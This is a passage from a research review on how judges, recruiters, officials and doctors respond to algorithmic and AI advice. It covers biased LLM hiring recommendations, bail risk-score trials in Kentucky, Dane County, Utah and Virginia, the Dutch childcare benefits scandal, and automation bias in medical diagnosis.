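*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people pass on a model's racial bias. In the experiment, 528 Americans screened CVs for 16 occupations, eight well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and eight poorly paid, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Two were qualified white men, two were qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was unqualified. ChatGPT wrote the CVs, and the researchers selected ones of similar quality for the four qualified men. Anyone who left out the unqualified man had to favour one racial group by choosing both of its candidates and only one from the other.

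Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with three kinds of simulated AI recommendation in random order. Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased advice recommended either two white candidates or two non-white candidates. For moderately biased advice, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates, and used either that rate or its reverse. For the well-paid jobs, the measured rate of preferring white candidates ranged from 61% against Hispanic candidates to about 84% against Black candidates.

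The table shows how often participants chose more white candidates than non-white ones.

| Advice shown | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

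When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When it was severely biased, they resisted a little but still sided with it in 85% to 91% of cases. They copied a preference for non-white candidates about as readily as one for white candidates. Even among participants who called the advice poor, an exploratory analysis found that severe bias towards non-white candidates lowered the chance of favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs by about 45 percentage points.

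The round without advice always came first, so practice could explain some of the difference between it and later rounds, but not why people shown opposite recommendations made opposite choices. The experiment is good causal evidence that biased advice can produce biased decisions in people who show little bias without it.

It is much less clear how far the result applies to real recruiters. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI and had little else to go on. The advice served as a tie-breaker, so the experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because an AI preferred someone else. Many participants may not have been reading carefully, since they chose the unqualified man in 345 of the 2,300 rounds. The researchers dropped those rounds and another 429 affected by an error in the recommendations,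 which left 1,526. Participants also weren't hiring for their own teams or using a real system whose record could have taught them to distrust it.

Participants also showed no significant racial preference without advice, so a fair adviser had almost no bias to remove. An office that is already prejudiced could respond differently. In the hiring experiment, evaluators who thought men were better developers rated men and women more equally after seeing an AI's scores.

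Before screening the CVs, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, here between race and social status. The University of Washington announced that bias dropped 13% in this group, but the paper's evidence is weaker than that. The 13% is the increase in preference for Black candidates in well-paid jobs. For Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6% fall in preference in poorly paid jobs. Taking the test first changed how participants' preferences differed between well-paid and poorly paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so an employer shouldn't rely on the test to protect applicants from a biased adviser.

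These participants followed the model very closely, but that does not in itself count against AI advice, because advice can correct bias only if officials follow it. Wilson called this copying "a bright side" of the findings, because a fairer model should lead people to fairer decisions. The two views differ on how good the model is and whether people follow it as closely when they have their own reasons to disagree.

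### A risk score can change priorities

The harms described so far come from a biased model, but *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) argues that even advice that improves people's predictions can make their decisions worse. A judge is supposed to weigh the risk of releasing a defendant against that person's liberty. A score that measures only risk may lead the judge to give risk more weight, even though nobody intended this when the score was introduced.

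This is difficult to test, because a judge who detains more people after seeing a score may simply have learned that those people are riskier. Green and Chen split 2,140 online participants into groups. Some decided whether to detain defendants or whether to reject applicants for government home improvement loans. Others only estimated how risky the same people were. Half of each group saw a risk score, which gave a percentage but no recommendation. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each person as a measure of how risky the deciders thought that person was.

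The researchers then compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk. If r is perceived risk in tens of percentage points (so 3 means 30%), the bail results were approximately

log-odds of detention without the score = −2.74 + 0.60r

log-odds of detention with the score = −3.88 + 0.87r

The score made participants more lenient towards people they considered low-risk and harsher towards people they considered high-risk, with the effect reversing at a risk of about 42%. It reduced the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant at 30% risk and increased it by 8.7 points for one at 60%.

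Black defendants had higher perceived risk on average, so they gained less from this. In simulations that isolated the change in weighing from the change in estimates, detention fell by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the gap grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the measure, as with the imaginary adviser that reduced wrongful refusals in both groups but widened the gap.

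The loan results look worse for the score. It lowered the average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. That should have led to more loans, but rejections went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a change too small to be statistically significant. In the simulations, rejections would have fallen to 14.9% if the estimates alone had changed. They came to 23.2% instead, and Green and Chen attribute the 8.3-point difference to participants becoming more averse to risk. Participants didn't seem to notice this change, since those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

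The evidence is fairly strong that better predictions failed to produce more lending. The evidence that the score changed people's priorities is weaker, because nobody measured how risky participants thought each applicant was. They may have been rejecting the riskiest fifth or so of applicants however risky those applicants actually were, in which case lower risk estimates would not lead to more lending. In the bail task, a score that brought participants' own risk estimates closer together would make their decisions follow the average more closely, even if their priorities stayed the same. Green and Chen say their data rule out a related explanation, that the score only made people more confident.

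The participants were also members of the public, with no experience of the trade-offs that judges and loan officers make. Green and Chen cite research in which professionals show many of the same biases. This makes it plausible that the result holds for officials, but doesn't establish it.

### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

Many systems turn a score into a recommendation, which requires someone to choose a cutoff. Scores and recommendations usually arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. In Kentucky, Albright found a period when judges who already had the scores began to receive recommendations as well.

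Kentucky judges set bail by phone within 24 hours after a defendant was booked into jail, and usually took a few minutes to decide. A court officer described the case and could give a risk level from a checklist, where 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. In June 2011 a new state law made release without money bail the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

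If recommendations only inform judges, this one should have made no difference, because it depended entirely on a risk level that was already available. Albright's alternative is that a recommendation makes some mistakes less costly to the judge. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake. When a judge sets money bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can tell whether jail was necessary. In her model the judge compares two expected costs:

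cost of lenient bail = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

cost of money bail = chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail. If the judge gives blame for misconduct a weight of 4 and detention a weight of 1, the judge's expected loss is 0.8 with lenient bail and 0.5 with money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the law recommends leniency, the judge can point to it if the defendant misbehaves. If that halves the blame, the expected loss with lenient bail falls to 0.4 and the judge chooses it, although the defendant's risk is unchanged.

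Albright tested this in two ways on about 131,000 cases. One test compared the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk cases with the change for high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk cases.

The other design compares cases just below and just above the 14-point cutoff. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. The recommendation can't explain all of that gap, since judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high" for those cases, and people just above the cutoff were more likely to have a felony conviction. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law. The remaining 6.2 points, on a base of 16%, are an increase of about 40% in lenient bail for these marginal cases.

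However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Some may not have considered it before, in which case part of the effect came from the score. To estimate how many, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. This suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or roughly 30% to 40%.

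Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors. Judges had little need of a checklist to see that these defendants were low-risk.

This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. The evidence that it does so by shifting blame is weaker, because the study did not measure blame. Judges may instead have felt obliged to do what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright supports the blame explanation with some anecdotes. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

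If blame is the reason, it can push decisions in either direction. In Kentucky it led to leniency because the state had set a lenient cutoff. Judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32% of cases, but the state recommended it in 90%. To match judges' earlier rate, the state would have had to recommend leniency only below 4 points. It could also have encouraged judges to be harsher by using the same checklist with a cutoff of 2. Albright also cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

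### Passing on bias and laundering it

A recruiter who follows a racist AI recommendation passes on its bias. That bias is laundered only if the AI's involvement also makes someone see the decision as fairer or the recruiter as less responsible. Wilson and colleagues measured which candidates participants chose, but did not ask anyone else to judge those choices. A researcher could test for laundering by showing people the same biased shortlist, telling half of them that an AI had helped draw it up, and asking them all how fair it was and who was to blame.

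Laundering does not require copying, because an official who has already decided to reject someone can look for a score that supports the decision and cite it afterwards. Removing the bias from the model would not necessarily stop this, since the official could use even an accurate score to justify a decision made for other reasons. But in Kentucky, the recommendation may have shielded judges from blame without hiding any biased decision.

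### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state helps parents pay for childcare. It pays in advance and checks claims later. During the 2010s the tax authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, and some had to pay back thousands of euros.

The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the benefits office's use of nationality in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). It reported that the office had a "risk classification model" that automatically selected risky applications for staff to look into, and that one of the model's indicators used the applicant's nationality. The regulator found this unlawful, because the office could have used less intrusive information, and discriminatory, because there was no objective justification for treating people differently.

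The model directed officials' attention, but officials also discriminated without it. Staff used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud, which the regulator also found discriminatory. The office had also kept data it did not need on the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. Researchers have separately studied, in experiments with Dutch civil servants, whether officials trust high scores more readily for some nationalities than for others.

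What happened to people under suspicion depended on the law and other institutions. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and honest mistakes. Agencies had a financial incentive to find fraud even where there was none, and the administrative courts knew how devastating the policy was but failed to protect people. The inquiry also found that the government had shared "unsubstantiated risk scores", which made the harm worse.

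The inquiries give good evidence that the model discriminated, but they can't show how many fewer parents would have suffered without it. There was no second tax authority without a model to compare against, and officials who were already discriminating might have singled out many of the same families.

The scandal also shows how laundering could work. The tax authority kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, being on it raised a parent's risk score in the childcare benefits system. One official's suspicion could therefore reach another official as a high score, which would look like independent evidence if the second official didn't know where it came from.

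The tax authority also concealed its use of nationality, whether or not it meant to. When the regulator asked in July 2017, the authority replied that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that the authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete. An outsider who saw only that a system had selected a family could not have known that nationality was one of the reasons.

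But the model protected the institution from blame only for a time. In 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). It fined the ministry another €3.7 million over the blacklist, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal, though it regrouped 225 days later. The 2024 inquiry held the legislature, the executive and the judiciary responsible for failing to protect people, and criticised members of parliament for encouraging the crackdown on fraud.

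The inquiry also warned that the patterns behind the scandal were still in place. In October 2025 the campaign group Bits of Freedom wrote that the regulator had found half the tax authority's algorithms unsubstantiated and discriminatory. The tax authority considers that conclusion exaggerated.

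## The view that human discretion decides the result

People who hold the third view think judges and other officials have their own aims, such as keeping teenagers out of prison or avoiding a scandal. They expect officials to use AI advice when it suits those aims and override it when it doesn't, so its average effect is small however good or bad the model is. Supporters and critics of AI advice, by contrast, both tend to assume that officials will mostly follow it.

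Simple arithmetic gives this view some support. For yes-or-no decisions,

fall in the error rate = share of decisions the advice changes × (share of those changes that correct a mistake − share that introduce one)

If advice changes 6% of a court's decisions and every change corrects a mistake, the error rate falls by 6 percentage points. If 60% of the changes correct a mistake and 40% introduce one, it falls by only 1.2 points. Advice therefore has little effect on accuracy, good or bad, when officials rarely change their minds.

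Strong evidence supports this view's claim that officials' discretion influences the effect of AI advice. The view also makes the bolder claim that the average effect will be small however good the model is. This is much harder to support, because the courts that researchers have studied mostly used weak models.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

The best-known evidence is the trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a court commissioner (usually called a "judge" in the papers) either releases the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, the judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial, including only each person's first arrest.

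The PSA's recommendation could be calculated for every case, whether or not the judge saw it. The percentages below come from the case counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set cash bail, PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
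| All cases in which the judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), a real but small effect. When the PSA recommended cash bail, a judge who had seen the recommendation still rejected it 48% of the time. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

High agreement between judges and the PSA can be mistaken for obedience. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but 70% is how often judges agreed with it *without* having seen it. In both halves of the trial, most of the agreement came from cases in which the judge would have made the decision the PSA recommended anyway.

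The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing that may show how the advice worked. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. Commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call", said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", and released him. One hearing can't show what was typical. But if officials follow advice mostly in cases they consider close, it will change few decisions, mostly ones where they saw little difference between the options.

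Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice made no significant difference to the judge's total error rate, or to how often the judge imposed needless cash bail or released someone who was then arrested again. They also found no significant difference when they looked separately at white and non-white defendants, or at men and women. The results were similar when they split the cases by what the PSA had recommended, so there was no sign that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to override.

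### Measuring a change in unseen errors

Nobody can observe needless bail directly, but random assignment reveals how much the advice changed it, because both halves of the trial contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The same reasoning can uncover a shift from one kind of error to the other. Suppose each half has 1,000 cases:

| | Without advice | With advice |
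|---|---|---|
| People released | 700 | 680 |
| Released, then rearrested (false negatives) | 175 | 165 |
| Released, not rearrested | 525 | 515 |
| People given cash bail | 300 | 320 |

False negatives fall by 10. Correct releases also fall by 10, so false positives must have risen by 10, meaning 10 more people received cash bail they did not need. Total errors stay the same, but the court now demands money from 20 more people.

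With the weight ℓ on false positives, the change in weighted errors per 1,000 cases is −10 + 10ℓ. A court that sets ℓ at 2 would consider the advice harmful, and one that sets it at a half would consider it helpful. The overall error rate can stay the same while errors shift from one kind to the other, so it matters that neither kind changed significantly in Dane County.

This method works only if the advice affects defendants' behaviour solely through the judge's decision, so Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that defendants don't know whether the judge has seen the PSA. That assumption looks doubtful, because the prosecution and defence lawyers also received the PSA and Asmus mentioned it aloud in front of the defendant, according to the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Defendants' knowledge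 would distort the results only if it changed how they behaved after release, which seems unlikely. The lawyers' access does change what the trial tested, because some of the effect on decisions may have come from lawyers changing their arguments.

### The score and a language model deciding alone

The trial gives little support to those who think AI advice corrects bias and that the judge wasted sound advice by overriding the PSA so often. The data allow only a range of estimates for how the PSA would have performed alone, but even the lowest estimate of needless bail is higher than the judge's figure. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant reduction in false negatives to make up for this. For non-white defendants, the PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher than the unaided judge's.

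They ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open-source language model that is now well behind the best available. They gave it only the few facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 would also have imposed much more needless bail than the judge, overall and in every subgroup. Because it had so few facts, the result is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the whole file.

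Whether the judge beats the PSA depends on ℓ, which is how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100. The judge did better when a false positive was treated as at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. At lower values, the data did not clearly favour either one. For white defendants and for women, the comparison was inconclusive at every value. A court that worries mainly about releasing dangerous people therefore can't conclude from this trial that its judges do better or worse than the PSA.

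Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for the best rule for when to show the judge the PSA. The rule they found would show it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence. Even though they chose this rule after seeing the results, it would have lowered the error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

These results make Dane County a poor example for the bold claim, because discretion can't have wasted the model's benefits if the model had few. By overriding the PSA, the judge probably spared some people needless bail.

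### The final results

Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present their findings as an illustration of the method. The trial took place in one county, and they do not say in the paper how many people made the decisions. If only a few did, the results may reflect those people's habits.

The researchers call their estimates relatively precise, but the trial could still have missed small benefits. A rough calculation from the number of cases, without adjusting for defendants' characteristics, puts the margin of error for the total error rate at about plus or minus 7 percentage points. The advice raised agreement by only 5.6 points. Even if every extra agreement had corrected a mistake, the trial could easily have failed to detect the improvement.

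The final report also found almost no effect on outcomes, although Danser and colleagues confirm that the PSA changed decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the shift was to bail of $500 or less. Police rearrested people in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% of cases without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

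*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a memo by a county manager (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that from January 2020 the court would get the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody. The county made this change without waiting for these results, and the final report came out four years later.

Danser and colleagues' best guesses for the lack of effect are that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County and that cash bail itself deterred hardly anyone. People with high scores there missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The researchers estimate that the bail decision would change whether a person misbehaves for only about 5% of those arrested.

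If that is right, even a perfect adviser could have lowered the rearrest rate by no more than about 5 percentage points, and a realistic one would have done far less. If advice led a court to demand bail from 56 more people in every 1,000, and bail deterred 5% of those 56, the court would prevent about three arrests. In Dane County the overall use of bail barely rose, so the effect was probably even smaller.

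Neither of these explanations is about discretion. A more obedient judge would have had the same weak score and the same ineffective bail.

### A larger trial in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), by the same research group, reports on a larger trial of the PSA and analyses 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah. Judges there made the first bail decision from a file, with no hearing. They saw the charges, a short sworn statement from the police officer, any criminal record they chose to look up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA.

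The Utah judges never met the defendants, so they had little chance to notice anything the file omitted, yet they disagreed with the PSA more often than the judge in Dane County did. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about 65% of cases. Judges released 18% of defendants when they had not seen the PSA and 24% when they had. Judges who had seen it still demanded cash bail from about 72% of the people it recommended releasing.

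In Utah, judges' agreement with the PSA rose by about 6 percentage points, almost the same as in Dane County, but the consequences were different. In Dane County the judge and the PSA disagreed in both directions, so some defendants got harsher decisions and others got more lenient ones. In Utah nearly all the disagreement came from judges being harsher than the PSA, so even a small rise in agreement made decisions more lenient overall, and nearly 30% more people went free without bail. That increase is too large to be chance in a trial of this size, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that advice has little effect on average. The effect depended on how far, and in which direction, the recommendations differed from what judges already did. Each jurisdiction chooses its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation, so much of that difference depends on local policy.

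Whether the extra releases made decisions better depends partly on a question that the Dane County analysis left out. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released without it, even if bail would not stop them. Imai and colleagues instead divide defendants into four types:

| Type | If released without bail | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
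| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |

Bail prevents a new arrest only in the "preventable" group. A risk score can't separate these people from the "hopeless" ones, because both would be rearrested after release. Suppose 25 of every 100 defendants would be rearrested after release, and bail would prevent only 5 of those arrests. The simpler method would count bail as the right decision for all 25, although 20 of them would be rearrested anyway.

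Nobody can see which type a defendant belongs to, so the researchers estimated average results under many assumptions about how bad bail, crime and regret over unnecessary bail are. The worse they assumed bail to be, the wider the range of other assumptions under which the judges did better with the PSA. In the remaining cases, it was often unclear whether judges did better with or without it. The trial shows that the advice made judges more lenient, but whether it improved their decisions depends on value judgments that can't be settled with data.

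### Why Virginia's judges overrode the score

These trials measure how often judges override advice but reveal little about why. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines their reasons in Virginia. In the early 2000s the state began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies so that judges could keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, but judges still made the final decision.

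Judges did respond to the score. In a working paper with the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just either side of the cutoff for low risk. Those who barely qualified for a recommendation of diversion (an alternative to jail or prison) were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful.

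To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in eligible cases with changes in cases that never received a score. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the sample was large, with about 64,600 cases reported in the *Online Appendix* (2023). Incarceration rose by 1.0 percentage point and felony reconviction within three years rose by 0.8 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The margin of error for reconviction runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.8, on a base of 19%, which makes the hoped-for improvement in public safety unlikely.

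Judges departed from the score in consistent ways. In one comparison, Stevenson and Doleac controlled for the risk score, the state guidelines' recommended sentence, and the judge. Young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, and women about 12% shorter than men. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others.

The leniency towards young people looks deliberate. Judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. A risk score rates young people as higher risk, because they reoffend more and age is one of its strongest predictors. If judges refuse to imprison people for being young, they are rejecting some of the score's best information, and a more accurate score would not change their minds. This is the best argument for the bold claim that human discretion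 decides the result, because the disagreement is about the purpose of sentencing rather than who will reoffend.

In a New York study, an algorithm seemed to choose much better than judges whom to jail. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that some of the judges' apparent bad prediction in such studies was reluctance to jail young people. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rambachan allowed for goals like sparing the young in his test and still found systematic mistakes.

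The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to defend. Facts missing from the data might explain part of the gap, but judges using their discretion in a prejudiced way would also produce such a gap. The score did not detectably change racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black ones. Albright found that judges in Kentucky also followed lenient recommendations unevenly, which widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same scores. Discretion can therefore protect one group from a score's harsh effects while adding to the harm for another.

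### Simulated obedience

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the recommendations. They conclude in the published paper that this would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. In the working paper, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants' after Virginia introduced the score, and their relative sentence length rose by 12%. With full compliance, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

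The benefit is less certain than the published summary suggests, because a recommendation for diversion does not specify a sentence and the researchers had to assume one. Sentences became shorter on average under all four alternative assumptions in the appendix, but the effect on the incarceration rate ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 5. The largest fall comes from assuming that every low-risk defendant avoids jail. The rise comes from assuming that each high-risk defendant receives the average sentence of similar people, probably because that average is almost never zero even when some of those people went free. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that full compliance would have slightly increased reoffending, according to a simulation that assumes jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score.

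So discretion had both good and bad effects in Virginia. If judges had followed the tool more closely, they would probably have locked up fewer low-risk adults, as the legislature intended, but they would have been much harsher on young people.

The state's separate score for sex offenders is a clearer example of officials using advice for their own ends. Virginia designed it to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders and gave judges no matching recommendation to be lenient with the rest. People just above the cutoff received sentences 34% longer than people just below it, but sentences for sex offenders overall became shorter after Virginia introduced the score. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, as Albright proposed for the recommendations in Kentucky. Several judges told them that a judge faces far worse consequences for releasing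 someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have, but the evidence that this explains the shorter sentences is indirect.

### Weak tools and effects that cancel out

In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi largely agree with the discretion view, but only for the tools courts have used so far. They find no evidence that judges rely too much on scores, and the declining influence of Virginia's score suggests that they don't. Even members of the public, who have less reason to trust their own judgment, often ignore advice. In one experiment the review describes, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction.

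The review acknowledges that its literature search was not exhaustive and that the good studies cover a few tools, nearly all of them American. It also describes Dane County as the only randomised field trial, so its conclusion does not account for the rise in releases in Utah.

A critic of the discretion view can accept all these results and still reject the bold claim. One reason is that large effects in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. Suppose advice lowers the error rate of half the judges in a court by 4 points and raises it by 4 points for the other half. The average effect is zero, but the court could lower its overall error rate by 2 points by giving the advice only to the first half. Something like this is plausible, since Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that some judges beat an algorithm when they override it while others do worse. In Virginia, too, people with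 high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones, which the overall figures did not show. The Dane County trial found no sign of opposite effects by race or sex, but it did not report results for individual judges.

The other reply is that the tools predicted too poorly to show what advice can do. Virginia's score had an area under the curve of 0.579, where a coin toss would get 0.5. The PSA does somewhat better in most places. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research*, a summary from an organisation that promotes the tool, reports 0.62 to 0.65 in Fulton County, Georgia. Among people awaiting trial in New Jersey, 9% of those with the lowest score for new crime faced a charge for another offence, compared with 53% of those with the highest. The PSA may therefore have been unusually uninformative in Dane County, in which case a court elsewhere could get more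 from it.

But a better tool may not be available for every decision. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model for Virginia with a more flexible method and many more facts about each case, and its area under the curve was only 0.591. People convicted of similar nonviolent felonies are hard to tell apart with any algorithm. For decisions like these, both sides give courts much the same practical advice, which is not to expect a score to achieve much.

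The two sides disagree about decisions where a much better model exists. None of these court studies varied the quality of the advice, so none can show whether judges would follow a strong model more often than a weak one. A trial could test this by randomly giving the same judges a strong model's advice in some cases and a weak model's in others. If human discretion decides the result regardless of the model's quality, the judges' error rates should be about the same with either model.

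## Do professionals give AI advice too much weight or too little?

Medicine is a better place than the courts to study how people treat good advice. Some medical AI is more accurate than most of the doctors it advises, whereas most of the scores that judges see predict badly. Researchers can also test doctors on old or invented cases with known answers.

Doctors made both mistakes in these experiments. Some gave up a correct diagnosis because an AI suggested a wrong one, and others hardly reacted to predictions that were better than their own. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) gives a common explanation, that novices over-rely on AI because they are worse at noticing its errors, while experts may under-rely on it. Experience seems to matter, but it explains less than whether researchers planted errors in the advice and whether doctors realised that the AI was looking at the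 same evidence as they were.

### How much weight advice deserves

When the advice is a number, psychologists often measure its influence like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 40%, sees an AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the doctor has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, and a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's cancer risk estimates a weight of about 0.54.

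Neither figure is too high or too low in itself. If the doctor's errors and the AI's are unrelated, and neither leans to one side, the most accurate mix gives the AI a weight of

(doctor's typical error)² ÷ [(doctor's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

Two equally accurate estimates should each get a weight of 0.5. If the doctor is typically off by 15 points and the AI by 10, the AI's estimate should get about 0.69, so a doctor who gave it 0.54 would be giving it too little weight, despite trusting it more than their own judgment. This calculation assumes that the doctor and the AI don't tend to make the same errors, but they probably do when both are looking at the same X-ray.

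### Planted errors

The most direct way to test whether doctors give AI advice too much weight is to give them advice that researchers know is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial of this kind with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, and could look at suggestions from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, now well out of date) if they wanted to. Half of the physicians got error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients.

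Three doctors then graded the answers on reasoning as well as diagnosis, without knowing which suggestions each physician had seen. Physicians with the correct suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with correct suggestions and 76.1% of the time with the flawed set.

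Those averages probably understate the effect of a wrong suggestion. Half of the cases in the flawed set had correct suggestions, so if the errors did no harm there, the loss in the other three cases was about 28 points. The averages also include physicians who never saw the suggestions, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

But the trial had no group working without AI, so we can't attribute the whole loss to automation bias. Suppose physicians would score 75% on a case by themselves and 90% with a correct suggestion. Physicians who see a wrong suggestion and ignore it will still score 75%, which is 15 points below those who saw a correct one, even though the wrong suggestion misled nobody. The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not how much worse it is than no advice.

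The mammography experiment is stronger evidence of overreliance, because the inexperienced radiologists who did so badly after wrong suggestions would almost certainly have done better by themselves. But they had been given a reason to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the researchers first showed them ten mammograms on which the suggestion was always right.

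Some of this deference may have little to do with whether the advice comes from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

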